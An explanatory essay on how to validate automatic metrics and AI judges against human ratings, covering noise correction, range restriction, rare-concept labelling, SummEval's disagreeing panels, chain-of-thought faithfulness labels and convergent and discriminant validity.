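$$r_{AH} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(A, T)}{\sigma_A \sigma_H} = r_{AT}\,\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_H} = r_{AT}\sqrt{r_{HH}}$$

Statisticians call this lowering attenuation. To correct for it, they divide by the square root of the reliability:

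$$r_{AT} = \frac{r_{AH}}{\sqrt{r_{HH}}}$$

If a metric correlates at 0.45 with one rater, and the rater's reliability is 0.52, the corrected correlation is 0.45 / √0.52, or 0.62. The correction should normally cover only random error in the labels. Correcting for random error in the metric is also possible, but an overseer has to use the metric with its errors.

The alternative to correcting is to average several raters. Averaging $k$ raters leaves the variance of $T$ unchanged and divides the error variance by $k$. The reliability of the average follows from this, in what psychologists call the Spearman-Brown formula:

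$$r_{kk} = \frac{k\,r_{HH}}{1 + (k-1)\,r_{HH}}$$

If three raters each have a reliability of 0.52, their average has a reliability of 1.56 / 2.04, or 0.76. The metric should then have an observed correlation of about 0.55 with that average, although the metric itself has not changed.

| Raters per text | Reliability of their average | Highest possible correlation | Expected correlation for this metric |
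|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |

The third column gives the upper limit on a metric's raw correlation with the raters. Even a metric that matched $T$ exactly would, on average, correlate at only 0.72 with a single rater, because it could not predict that rater's errors. A raw correlation of 0.65 is therefore close to the best possible result with one such rater but mediocre with ten.

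The ceiling also explains why judges often agree with people more than people agree with one another. Two people's labels both contain error, and their correlation is $r_{HH}$. A perfect metric would have a correlation of $\sqrt{r_{HH}}$ with each person, which is always higher. In *Chain of Risk*, the correlation between two people's scores for reasoning was 0.742, so the ceiling is 0.86. The judges' correlation with people was 0.799, or 0.93 after correction. This is a strong result, but a judge can beat human agreement just by tracking the common opinion with less random error than a person does.

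Judges can also pass this test and still fall short of the ceiling. In Han and colleagues' data, each annotator had a reliability of about 0.79, so the average of all three had a reliability of about 0.92 and a ceiling of 0.96. The best of the 54 judges had a correlation of 0.88 with that average, so random error in the labels accounts for only part of the gap between 0.88 and 1.

### Why noise may leave the choice of metric unchanged

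Often a developer only wants to know which of several metrics is best. Gottfredson argues that noise matters little here. Suppose an employer has two criteria that measure the same kind of performance, but one contains more random error. With a large enough sample, the employer will choose the same hiring tests using either criterion. The noisier one gives each test a proportionally lower weight, but the applicants rank in the same order, so the employer hires the same people.

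The attenuation formula shows why. If two metrics have correlations of 0.6 and 0.4 with $T$, their expected correlations with a single rater of reliability 0.52 are 0.43 and 0.29. Both shrink by the same factor, so the better metric still comes first. But the gap between them narrows from 0.20 to 0.14, so the researcher needs about twice as many labelled texts, or more, to detect it reliably. With 80 texts, chance could easily reverse the order.

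Gottfredson's argument has limits that matter for oversight. An employer who bases promotions directly on ratings will promote some people because of random error, and a developer who lets one annotator decide whether each text is safe has the same problem. Employers also need to know the criterion's reliability to work out how useful a selected test is. Similarly, the best of several metrics may still be too poor to rely on, and an uncorrected correlation cannot show whether it is. Most importantly, the argument holds only if both criteria measure the same thing.

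### Rare concepts and crowd workers

Averaging a few raters' judgments works much less well when what they are looking for is rare. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with image classification networks in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. Earlier researchers had shown people the images that activated a neuron most strongly and asked whether an explanation fitted them. This method can't show that an explanation is too broad. If a neuron responds only to poodles, "dog" fits all its top images, even though most dogs don't activate it. Oikarinen and colleagues instead wanted to measure the correlation, across a whole image collection, between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept. Having three people label every image would have cost about $600 per explanation.

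They first measured how often workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, made mistakes. They chose five neurons with unambiguous concepts, such as lizards, and had nine workers label each of 300 images whose contents were already known. The workers were wrong about 13% of the time.

That sounds tolerable, but suppose that 50 images in a collection of 50,000 contain a lizard. A worker with an error rate of 13% would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. The table gives the correlation between the labels and the truth if every image is equally likely to be mislabelled:

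| Labels | Error rate | Concept in half the images | Concept in 1 image in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 13% | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Majority of three workers | 4.6% | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| A very careful worker | 1% | 0.98 | 0.30 |

These figures are also upper limits on an explanation's score. An explanation whose true correlation with the neuron was 0.5 would score about 0.035 with one worker's labels for the rare concept. The same arithmetic applies to rare harms in a safety benchmark, where even a careful annotator's false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

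Oikarinen and colleagues used two techniques to get around this. One was Bayesian aggregation, which combines the workers' votes with a prior, an estimate of how likely the concept was before anyone voted. If $\pi$ is the prior, $\eta$ the error rate, and $a$ of $m$ workers say yes, the probability that the concept is present is:

$$\frac{\pi(1-\eta)^a\eta^{m-a}}{\pi(1-\eta)^a\eta^{m-a} + (1-\pi)\,\eta^a(1-\eta)^{m-a}}$$

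With a prior of 1% and an error rate of 13%, two yes votes out of two give only a 31% probability that the concept is present. A majority vote would treat it as definitely present. With a prior of 50%, the same two votes give 98%.

When Oikarinen and colleagues used the same 1% prior for every image, the method did about as well as majority voting. It reached the same accuracy at about a fifth of the cost only when the prior for each image came from SigLIP, an AI model that estimates how well a phrase matches an image. In their main study, two workers labelled each image. If they disagreed, their votes cancelled out and left only SigLIP's estimate, so the resulting standard is based partly on human judgment and partly on a model's estimates.

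This could favour explanations that come from the same model. Linear Explanations, which won the comparison, had used SigLIP's labels to choose its explanations. It also came first with the uniform prior, so its win did not depend on using SigLIP in the comparison, although doing so widened its lead on both networks.

The other technique, importance sampling, changes how images are chosen for labeling. A random sample of 90 images would probably contain no lizards. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate to predict which images would affect the correlation most, and drew those more often. They corrected for this in the calculation by giving those images less weight, so an image that was 20 times as likely to be drawn as under random sampling counted for a twentieth as much. Importance sampling was about as accurate as random sampling but needed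 only a thirtieth of the labels.

Together, the techniques reduced the estimated cost of evaluating 1,000 explanations from $108,000 to $720. In the test with real workers, estimates made on this budget were off by an average of about 12% with SigLIP's prior and 16% with a uniform prior.

The savings are large, but the method assumes that every image is equally easy to get wrong. People are more likely to mistake a salamander for a lizard than for a truck, and several workers may make the same mistake. Oikarinen and colleagues also acknowledge that combining ratings cannot give workers knowledge they lack, so their ratings may favour simple explanations over ones that require expertise.

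### What the corrections assume

All these methods assume that errors are random, independent between raters, and unrelated to the metric. If that holds, the corrected figure is a good estimate of how well the metric tracks $T$. But $T$ is the opinion of an unlimited panel, so it is the right target only if such a panel would be correct. That is plausible for clarity but much less so for the faithfulness of a chain of thought, because a thousand readers would have no better access to the model's internal process than two.

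When raters share an error, it becomes part of $T$. In the earlier example, the metric that mostly followed an alarming tone agreed better with human labels (0.66) than the metric that followed the target (0.48). Any two of those raters would correlate at 0.72, and half of that correlation would come from the tone. Correcting for attenuation raises 0.66 to 0.78 and 0.48 to 0.57. The correction makes the worse metric look excellent, and so would hiring more raters of the same kind.

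If annotators discuss their labels before settling on them, as in FaithCoT-Bench, the researcher will overestimate how reliable independent judgments are and correct too little for noise.

### When there is no reliable signal

Correcting for noise cannot help when raters' scores have nothing measurable in common. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on planning an analysis of genetic data to predict which lung cancer patients would respond to immunotherapy. The models had access to a package of research skills in only some of the attempts. Two experts rated the 21 outputs from 1 to 7 without knowing which had been produced with the skills. Outputs produced with the skills averaged 0.39 points higher, but the two experts' scores for the same output differed by an average of 0.67 points.

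Yao and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which compares the differences between outputs with the differences between raters. It was −0.15 for one expert's rating of overall quality and −0.36 for the average of the two experts' ratings. The correction for attenuation uses the square root of the reliability, so it cannot be calculated from these negative estimates. The true reliability cannot be negative if the raters' errors are independent. Yao and colleagues explain that a negative estimate can occur in a small sample when the outputs vary little compared with how much the raters disagree. The true value may be zero or slightly above it.

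Adding experts would be impractical when reliability is this low. For methodological quality, the estimated reliability of a single expert was 0.02. If that estimate is accurate, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that it would take 196 experts to reach a reliability of 0.80.

The experts may still have been competent. Both groups of outputs averaged between 5 and 6 on the seven-point scale, and if the outputs were all about equally good, the experts had few differences in quality to detect. The same two people might have agreed well on a set that included some terrible plans. Reliability and the correlation between a metric and human labels both depend on how much quality varies in the sample, as well as on the raters.

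### The dispute over corrections in hiring

Personnel psychologists have corrected correlations for decades and still disagree about how to do it, including which measure of reliability to use. In *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996), Viswesvaran and colleagues found a mean correlation of 0.52 between supervisors rating the same worker's overall performance. They warned against using a single rater's consistency instead, which was always higher. If a supervisor consistently dislikes a worker, that correction would treat the dislike as part of the worker's performance.

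*An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024), a newer analysis of 132 samples, estimates the reliability at 0.65 overall, 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other workers. The researchers advise against using one average for every job. With a reliability of 0.65 instead of 0.52, an observed correlation of 0.45 corrects to 0.56 rather than 0.62. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that choosing a low reliability to be cautious has the opposite effect, because a lower reliability produces a larger correction.

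Their main concern is a different correction, for range restriction, which is the shrinking of a correlation when only high scorers are compared, as with the wartime pilots. Let $U$ be the standard deviation among applicants divided by the standard deviation among workers. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, and the employer selected on the test alone, the correlation $r$ among workers implies this correlation among applicants:

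$$r_{\text{applicants}} = \frac{rU}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(U^2 - 1)}}$$

The corrected correlation depends heavily on $U$. An influential 1983 analysis of a US government aptitude test had no data on applicants, so it estimated their spread by pooling workers from many jobs, which gave a $U$ of about 1.5. Sackett and colleagues used newer data and accounted for applicants for one job being more alike than the whole workforce, and got 1.06. The formula above turns an observed correlation of 0.25 into 0.36 with the older value and 0.26 with the newer one.

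Sackett and colleagues argue that the field had been overcorrecting systematically. Researchers usually took $U$ from studies in which employers had used the test to choose among applicants, and applied it to every study they were combining. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers had tested existing employees, who had almost never been hired on the basis of that test. Their scores would normally be only slightly restricted. The revised estimates, which also reflect some newer data, are mostly much lower than those in a standard 1998 summary:

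| Selection method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

A later analysis of 113 studies from this century put cognitive ability at 0.23, which moved it from fifth to twelfth place. Random error in a criterion shared by all the methods would have left their order unchanged, but corrections that differ between methods can change which method looks best.

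Critics reply that range restriction can occur even when there are no data on it, and that leaving out the correction makes good tests look worse than they are. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* (2023), Sackett and colleagues say that researchers should correct for range restriction whenever they have the necessary information. Without it, they prefer a small underestimate to a large overestimate. They also cite a 1984 review in which cognitive tests had an average correlation with performance of 0.34 when researchers tested existing employees, but 0.26 when employers had used the test to select applicants, as one would expect if selection on the test restricts scores more.

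*A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) found another source of overcorrection. Researchers had often used national norms for the spread of applicants' scores, but rising education has made applicants for the same occupation more alike. With recent occupational data, the correction was minimal in about 75% of cases. There is now strong evidence that the old uniform correction was too large, but it is less certain how much restriction remains in particular jobs. Sackett and colleagues also acknowledge that supervisors' ratings may be a deficient measure of job performance, a problem that neither correction addresses.

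### Hand-balanced validation samples

AI researchers often have the reverse of range restriction. In a balanced validation sample like the one in *Chain of Risk*, quality varies more than in the data the metric will grade, which raises correlations. Suppose a judge has a correlation of 0.80 with people on a balanced sample whose scores are spread twice as widely as in ordinary use. Setting $U$ to 0.5 in the formula gives a correlation of 0.55 in ordinary use. Human labels are also less reliable in ordinary use, so the reliability measured on the balanced sample is wrong for correcting results elsewhere.

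AI researchers who don't adjust for a balanced sample make the metric look better than it will be in use, so the cautious choice is to adjust. In hiring, the cautious choice is to leave out the correction for range restriction, because omitting it usually makes a test look slightly worse than it is.

AI researchers often have the information that psychologists lack. If a judge has graded every text, a researcher can compare the scores in the validation sample with the full distribution. An even better method is that of Oikarinen and colleagues, who gave every image a known chance of selection and weighted the results accordingly. A researcher who picks texts by hand until the categories look balanced cannot do this, because nobody knows how likely each text was to be chosen.

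Weighting can also show how imprecisely a small sample measures rare failures. Suppose a judge flags 1% of 1.2 million texts as unsafe, and people check a random 40 of the flagged texts and a random 40 of the rest. Each unflagged text in the sample represents 29,700 texts. If people find one dangerous text among those 40, the best estimate is that the judge missed 29,700 dangerous texts, more than twice the 12,000 it flagged. If they find none, the judge could still have missed thousands.

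## The view that a consistent panel may still measure the wrong thing

Averaging raters' scores, or correcting them for noise, gives a good estimate of what the raters' judgments have in common, but that may not be the property an overseer cares about. For researchers in the tradition of Cronbach and Meehl, the main question about any measure is whether it captures the intended property, and a panel's consistency doesn't show that it does.

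Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, gives an example from the testing of AI agents. Developers often test an agent on conversations with a customer simulated by another language model. If the simulator imitates some dialects badly, a panel can agree perfectly on how well the agent handled those conversations, but its scores will be poor evidence of how the agent would treat real speakers of those dialects.

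### Why reliability misses contamination and deficiency

In the earlier example, human labels gave equal weight to the target and to an irrelevant alarming tone. They agreed better with Metric 1, which weighted the target 0.3 and the tone 0.8, than with Metric 2, which weighted the target 0.8 and ignored the tone. Correcting for noise left the metrics in the wrong order, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.57, because the correction divides both correlations by the same number.

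A panel that responded only to the target, or only to the tone, could have exactly the same reliability:

| What the panel responds to | Reliability of one rater | Metric 1, corrected | Metric 2, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Target and tone equally | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Tone only | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0 |

A researcher who has only the labels cannot tell which row applies. Hiring more raters only brings the raw correlations closer to the corrected ones in the same row. Mild contamination does less harm, because with these two metrics the wrong one scores higher only if the panel's weight on tone is more than five-eighths of its weight on the target. But researchers cannot infer those weights from any agreement statistic.

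Deficiency can also put metrics in the wrong order. Suppose that a good explanation of a feature has to get two independent things equally right: which text activates the feature, and what the feature makes the model write. Raters who see only input passages can judge the first of these alone. Compare a metric that measures it perfectly and ignores the effect on the model's writing with a metric that measures both, giving each a weight of 0.6, with some random error:

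| Metric | Correlation with the panel, corrected | Correlation with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Inputs and effects | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The narrow metric gets a perfect result because it misses what the panel misses. The raters made no systematic mistakes about what they saw, so better training would not change the outcome. Whole collections of benchmarks can also omit important topics. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

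Widely used label sets may also be contaminated. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined five public sets used to validate judges. Predictors given only the surface form of the responses, such as their length, reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels. They matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, where people chose between chatbot answers and random guessing would match about half. Surface form may not have swayed the voters, since a longer answer can be better. But a judge that cannot assess quality could still agree with them about two-thirds of the time.

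Removing such a clue can create the opposite one. RewardBench, another of these sets, was meant to remove the advantage of long responses by making the preferred response no longer than the rejected one. The shorter response is now correct in 59.7% of pairs, so a judge that always picks the shorter response does better than chance.

### SummEval's two panels

Few benchmarks have two panels rate the same material, and fewer report each panel's ratings separately. SummEval, a benchmark for automatic summaries, does both. Its 1,600 summaries come from 16 systems that each summarized the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared both panels with six sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, each used as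 a judge.

The largest judge had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. The table compares this judge with how well people predicted the crowdworkers' ratings:

| Quality | One crowdworker with the other four | Experts with crowd | Judge with crowd | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.627 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.568 |
| Consistency | 0.628 | 0.006 | 0.025 | 0.605 |
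| Fluency | 0.618 | 0.052 | 0.028 | 0.433 |
| Relevance | 0.613 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.594 |

Having a weak judge cannot explain the gap. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.053. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the largest judge did.

Noise in the ratings does not explain the disagreement. The crowdworkers' average ratings had a reliability of 0.82 or 0.83 on every quality, and the experts' ranged from 0.71 to 0.96. Correcting for noise raises the judge's correlation with the crowdworkers on coherence only from 0.030 to 0.033. A developer who had only the crowdworkers' labels would have concluded that the judge was useless, even though those labels were reliable.

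Agreement would also have been a poor way to choose between the panels, because after one round of ratings each, the crowdworkers were more consistent than the experts. SummEval reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for the crowdworkers and 0.41 for the experts' first round. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 in a second round, when they could see one another's first scores.

Narayanan found the difference between the panels by computing $\eta^2$, the share of the variance in scores that a grouping accounts for. Grouping the summaries by the system that wrote them accounted for 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, but only 0.6% to 1.2% in the crowdworkers', and randomly shuffled scores give about 0.9%. Grouping by article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowdworkers' ratings, compared with about 6% by chance. The crowdworkers were responding, quite consistently,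 to something that all 16 summaries of an article shared. Ratings that do not distinguish between summarisers are of no use for comparing them, which is SummEval's purpose.

The test can show that a panel is unsuitable, but passing it doesn't show that a panel is good. A word count would pass easily, for example, because summary length varies greatly between systems, which account for 34% of the variance in its logarithm. The test also assumes that the ratings will be used to compare systems. Someone who wanted to know which articles are hard to summarise would need ratings that vary by article.

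The study also does not show that the experts were right. Both panels had the same instructions, but only the experts had a second round, which may have mattered as much as their expertise. Narayanan does not identify what caused the difference and warns against concluding that crowdworkers do poor work. The study covers one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt template. Similar checks are hard to run elsewhere because, of 13 resources Narayanan examined, only SummEval had the data to compare panels in this way on individual items.

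### Plausible and faithful explanations

SummEval's raters could read both the article and the summary, but people who label explanations of a model's reasoning cannot see the reasoning itself. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human ratings measure plausibility and should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

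Useful explanations can be unfaithful too. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words behind a model's answer. It actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be a false account of what the model did.

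The argument is strongest against ratings of how good an explanation looks. Readers can sometimes find evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, for example when every written step supports one answer and the model gives another. But finding no flaw does not show that the explanation is faithful, because the chain of thought may still have had nothing to do with the answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against using human labels of the correct answer to evaluate faithfulness. An explanation of a wrong answer can be just as faithful as an explanation of a right one, so any test that rewards correctness favours explanations that match what people think the model should have done.

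### Faithfulness labels and wrong answers

The FaithCoT-Bench labels may measure the wrong thing. Shen and colleagues told annotators to judge whether the chain of thought reflected the model's reasoning, regardless of whether the answer was correct, and said that a chain with factual or logical errors could still be faithful. But the annotators couldn't see the model's reasoning, so they worked from eight visible signs of unfaithfulness. One was an "invalid reasoning chain", such as nonsensical algebra in a maths problem. If a model relied on nonsensical algebra, its chain would count as unfaithful under that sign even though it meets the definition of faithful.

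One published example shows how much a label can depend on the reader's view of the text. A model was asked what the word "coma" originally stood for. It traced the word to the Greek for deep sleep and correctly answered that "coma" had not stood for anything. The annotation marks the chain of thought as unfaithful because it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation. This is a judgment about the argument's coherence, and it gives only indirect evidence about how the model reached its answer.

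The annotators agreed closely with one another, but their labels were also strongly related to whether the answer was right. Angdembay and colleagues give these counts:

| Final answer | Marked unfaithful | Marked faithful | Total | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 233 | 281 | 514 | 45% |
| Right | 107 | 682 | 789 | 14% |

Thus 233 of the 340 unfaithful chains (69%) ended in a wrong answer. Wrong answers and unfaithfulness may really be linked, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may guess and then invent a justification. Differences between subjects fit this account. Shen and colleagues found many chains that were both wrong and unfaithful on biomedical questions and on questions about common misconceptions, where a model may not know the answer. On logic puzzles, annotators often marked wrong chains as faithful, so they were not treating every mistake as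 unfaithful.

Alternatively, the correctness of the answers may have influenced the labels. Annotators saw the final answer, and Angdembay and colleagues consider it plausible that the annotators knew whether it was right. Mistakes also tend to produce the gaps and irrelevant steps on the list of signs. The influence of correctness could also explain the differences between subjects, since a reader can follow a faulty logical argument more easily than a faulty biomedical one and may be more willing to accept it as the model's real reasoning.

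Giving two groups of annotators the same chains with different answer keys could help settle the matter. If the group that believed an answer was wrong marked its chain as unfaithful more often, that belief would be influencing the labels, because both groups saw the same chain.

The 69% figure also depends on the version of the labels. In the original counts from Shen and colleagues, only 204 of 389 unfaithful chains (52%) had wrong answers. Wrong-answer chains were still marked unfaithful much more often than right-answer chains, at 52% against 23%. The number of right-answer chains marked unfaithful fell from 185 in the original version to 107 in the newer one, although the newer set is larger. Outsiders cannot trace which labels changed, because the older ones are no longer public. Angdembay and colleagues therefore limit their claim about where unfaithfulness occurs to this benchmark's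 annotations.

Angdembay and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score every chain for unfaithfulness without seeing the correct answer. Given a random pair of chains, one that annotators had labeled faithful and one they had labeled unfaithful, it scored the unfaithful chain higher 78% of the time. The figure was 83% when both answers were right and 68% when both were wrong, so the model's agreement with the annotators cannot come only from noticing wrong answers. But the model and the annotators read the same text, so both may be responding to skipped steps or abrupt turns, which holding correctness constant does not control for.

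### Ratings of top-activating inputs

Sometimes the problem is which examples the raters see. People who see only the images that most strongly activate a neuron cannot tell when an explanation is too broad, as the earlier poodle neuron case showed. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that such ratings measure only recall, here the share of strongly activating images that the explanation covers. The ratings ignore precision, the share of images matching the explanation that activate the neuron.

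Imagine a collection of 50,000 images in which a neuron is active on 50, all of them poodles. There are ten other poodles, on which it is silent. Three explanations would do equally well with raters:

| Explanation | Matching images | Recall | Precision | Correlation with activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 60 | 100% | 83% | 0.91 |
| Dog | 6,000 | 100% | 0.8% | 0.09 |
| Animal | 22,000 | 100% | 0.2% | 0.04 |

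Raters would agree unanimously, and correctly, that all 50 images show an animal, but a metric validated against their ratings would give high scores to vague explanations. The method also leaves out weaker activations, where a neuron may respond to something else entirely. The researcher has to show raters images on which the neuron is weakly active or silent, since better raters cannot fix either fault.

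### When metrics and users disagree

Low agreement between a metric and a panel is as hard to interpret as high agreement. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, studied explanations that describe what change to an input would make a model classify it differently. For example, a model might have classed a poisonous mushroom as edible if its odour had been different. They asked 167 people recruited online to rate 85 such explanations about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings on five questions, including whether it was plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

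The researchers compared the ratings with seven common metrics. One counts how many features of the input changed, and another measures how far the changed input is from the original. Across all 85 explanations, only the "trust score" correlated significantly with people's combined rating, at 0.31. This metric compares how close the changed input is to training examples of its new class and to those of other classes. The other six correlations were between -0.1 and 0.1.

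Results also varied between topics. Liedeker and colleagues take the mushroom ratings to show a preference for fewer and smaller changes, and the obesity ratings a preference for fuller explanations. On heart disease, no metric correlated significantly with the ratings. The researchers then tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics, using five kinds of predictive model. Four of the five kinds predicted ratings of new explanations less accurately, on average, than guessing the mean, and the fifth often failed to reach a solution.

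Liedeker and colleagues conclude that the metrics fail to capture important aspects of quality as users perceive it. That is fair if users' perceptions are the target, but the ratings also have weaknesses. Individual raters agreed little, and even their averages were only modestly reliable. The explanations' combined ratings had a standard deviation of 0.22 on a four-point scale, so they differed little in perceived quality, which left little for any metric to predict. With 25 to 30 explanations per topic, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more.

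The answers also show signs of a halo effect. A single factor accounted for 74% of the variation in answers to the five questions, even though one question, about whether the model's prediction was accurate, was quite different from the others. People may have formed one general impression and based all five answers on it. If so, the researchers made that impression their standard when they averaged the answers.

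Even perfect ratings might be the wrong standard for some of these metrics. A computer can count how many features changed and check whether the change alters the model's output, without confirmation from users. So the weak correlations could mean that the metrics are poor, that the ratings are poor, or that both are sound but measure different things. Deciding between these explanations takes evidence beyond the metrics and the ratings.

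### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Psychologists have a standard way of collecting that evidence. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, because both affect the score. They define reliability as agreement between very similar methods of measuring one trait, and validity as agreement between very different methods, which is called convergent evidence. Discriminant evidence is a test's low correlation with measures of other traits. A test of social intelligence is invalid if it mostly measures vocabulary, even if it correlates well with other tests of social intelligence.

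To get both kinds of evidence, researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods. Suppose that a judge and a human panel each rate texts for danger and for rudeness, with these invented correlations. The figures in brackets are reliabilities:

| | Judge: danger | Judge: rudeness | People: danger | People: rudeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: danger | (0.90) | | | |
| Judge: rudeness | 0.75 | (0.90) | | |
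| People: danger | 0.60 | 0.58 | (0.80) | |
| People: rudeness | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.70 | (0.80) |

The judge's danger scores have a correlation of 0.60 with people's danger ratings and 0.57 with people's rudeness ratings. A normal validation study would report the first figure, which sounds respectable without the second. Campbell and Fiske expect the correlations for the same trait across methods (0.60 and 0.62) to be clearly above zero, and these are. They should also exceed the correlations between different traits across methods (0.57 and 0.58), which they barely do. Ideally they would also exceed the correlations between different traits within one method (0.75 and 0.70), but they are well below these. With three or more traits, the correlations between traits should also follow the same pattern whichever method is used.

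The comparison is useful even when the methods are not fully independent. A judge and a panel read the same text, so a shared reaction to its tone could raise all four correlations between them, but it would not explain why the same-trait correlations were higher than the others. Campbell and Fiske call this difference evidence of relative validity. In the table it averages less than 0.04, so the judge and the panel show little agreement that is specific to danger.

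Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a study from the 1930s in which schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school. The ratings were reliable, at 0.74 to 0.89. But ratings of different traits correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, while each trait's ratings correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. The children had apparently rated how much they approved of each other.

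SummEval fails in a similar way if its two panels count as two methods. The crowdworkers' and experts' ratings of the same quality had correlations of at most 0.072, while ratings of different qualities within a panel had an average correlation of 0.54 for the crowdworkers and 0.44 for the experts. Even the judge's correlation with the experts on fluency, 0.43, is no higher than that 0.44. The same check applies outside summarisation. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), for example, compares the halo effect in language models that mark essays with that in trained human raters.

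A researcher who suspects a particular distraction can measure it directly. In the example of the alarming tone, let $A$ be Metric 1, $H$ the human labels and $D$ the tone. The correlation between the metric and the labels with tone held constant is:

$$r_{AH \cdot D} = \frac{r_{AH} - r_{AD}\,r_{HD}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AD}^2)(1 - r_{HD}^2)}} = \frac{0.66 - 0.8 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.64}} = 0.38$$

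For Metric 2, which ignores tone, the same formula gives 0.48 / √0.64 = 0.60. The better metric now ranks first, which correcting for noise could not achieve. But the method works only for distractions that someone has thought of and measured. And if dangerous texts do tend to sound alarming, holding tone constant removes part of the target.

Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims to test seven judges that check whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. Such a judge should keep its verdict when only the wording changes, and change it when a small edit makes the claim overreach. The researchers set the judges' cut-offs so that at least 90% of verdicts would stay the same after rewording, and 94.5% did. But only 31.9% of the edits that altered the substance changed the verdict. A test for bias alone would have given these judges high scores, and would have done the same for a program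 that always gives the same verdict.

The test still relies on human judgment, because human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. But their task was easier than rating a whole response for quality, since comparing two versions of a sentence takes less insight.

Measures that share a name may also disagree. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, measured the faithfulness of a chain of thought from a model's internals. They recorded which features were active when the model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning in writing. Some of their metrics scored the overlap between the two sets. For another, they deleted the shared features and recorded how far the probability of the answer fell. When the overlap was above the median, the fall was also above the median only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the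 two were unrelated. Wang and colleagues prefer the deletion test, partly because deleting the same number of other active features had almost no effect. But a developer who reported either score simply as "faithfulness" would hide a choice between two quite different measures.

### When to stop collecting evidence

Construct validation seems to have no clear stopping point, unlike an agreement study, which ends once the agreement figure is calculated. Researchers can always compare another trait or rule out another irrelevant influence, and a researcher who dislikes a result can blame the theory or the other measure. A developer who has to release a model next month may reasonably ask how much evidence is enough.

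Researchers can say when agreement is high enough only because they have adopted conventional thresholds. On a popular scale, a kappa above 0.61 counts as "substantial", but Caban notes that the scale was developed for behavioural research and has no special authority in AI evaluation.

Validation also takes less work once someone specifies which decision the scores will inform, because only doubts that could change that decision need to be resolved. Chen and colleagues follow the modern view that validity belongs to an interpretation of scores, not to the instrument that produces them. Suppose an overseer wants to know which of two models gives more dangerous answers. If both write in much the same tone, a judge's dislike of alarming language will affect their scores about equally, so the overseer has little need to investigate it. If one model is much blunter than the other, the overseer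 should check whether that dislike skews the comparison before relying on it.

Validation does not require perfection. Campbell and Fiske examined 22 personality traits of trainee psychologists, as rated by the trainees themselves, their teammates and the assessment staff. No trait met their requirements perfectly in every comparison, but 13 did far better than chance in all of them. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that an explanation simplifies a model's reasoning, so researchers can always find inputs for which it is wrong. They prefer to ask whether a method is "sufficiently faithful" for a given task or type of input, though they leave it to others to define what is sufficient.

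Researchers can also make it harder to explain away bad results by writing down in advance which findings would count against a metric. Before running their test, Chen and colleagues set the level of human agreement they required. They also decided to report a judge's sensitivity as uninterpretable if its verdict changed too often when only the wording changed.

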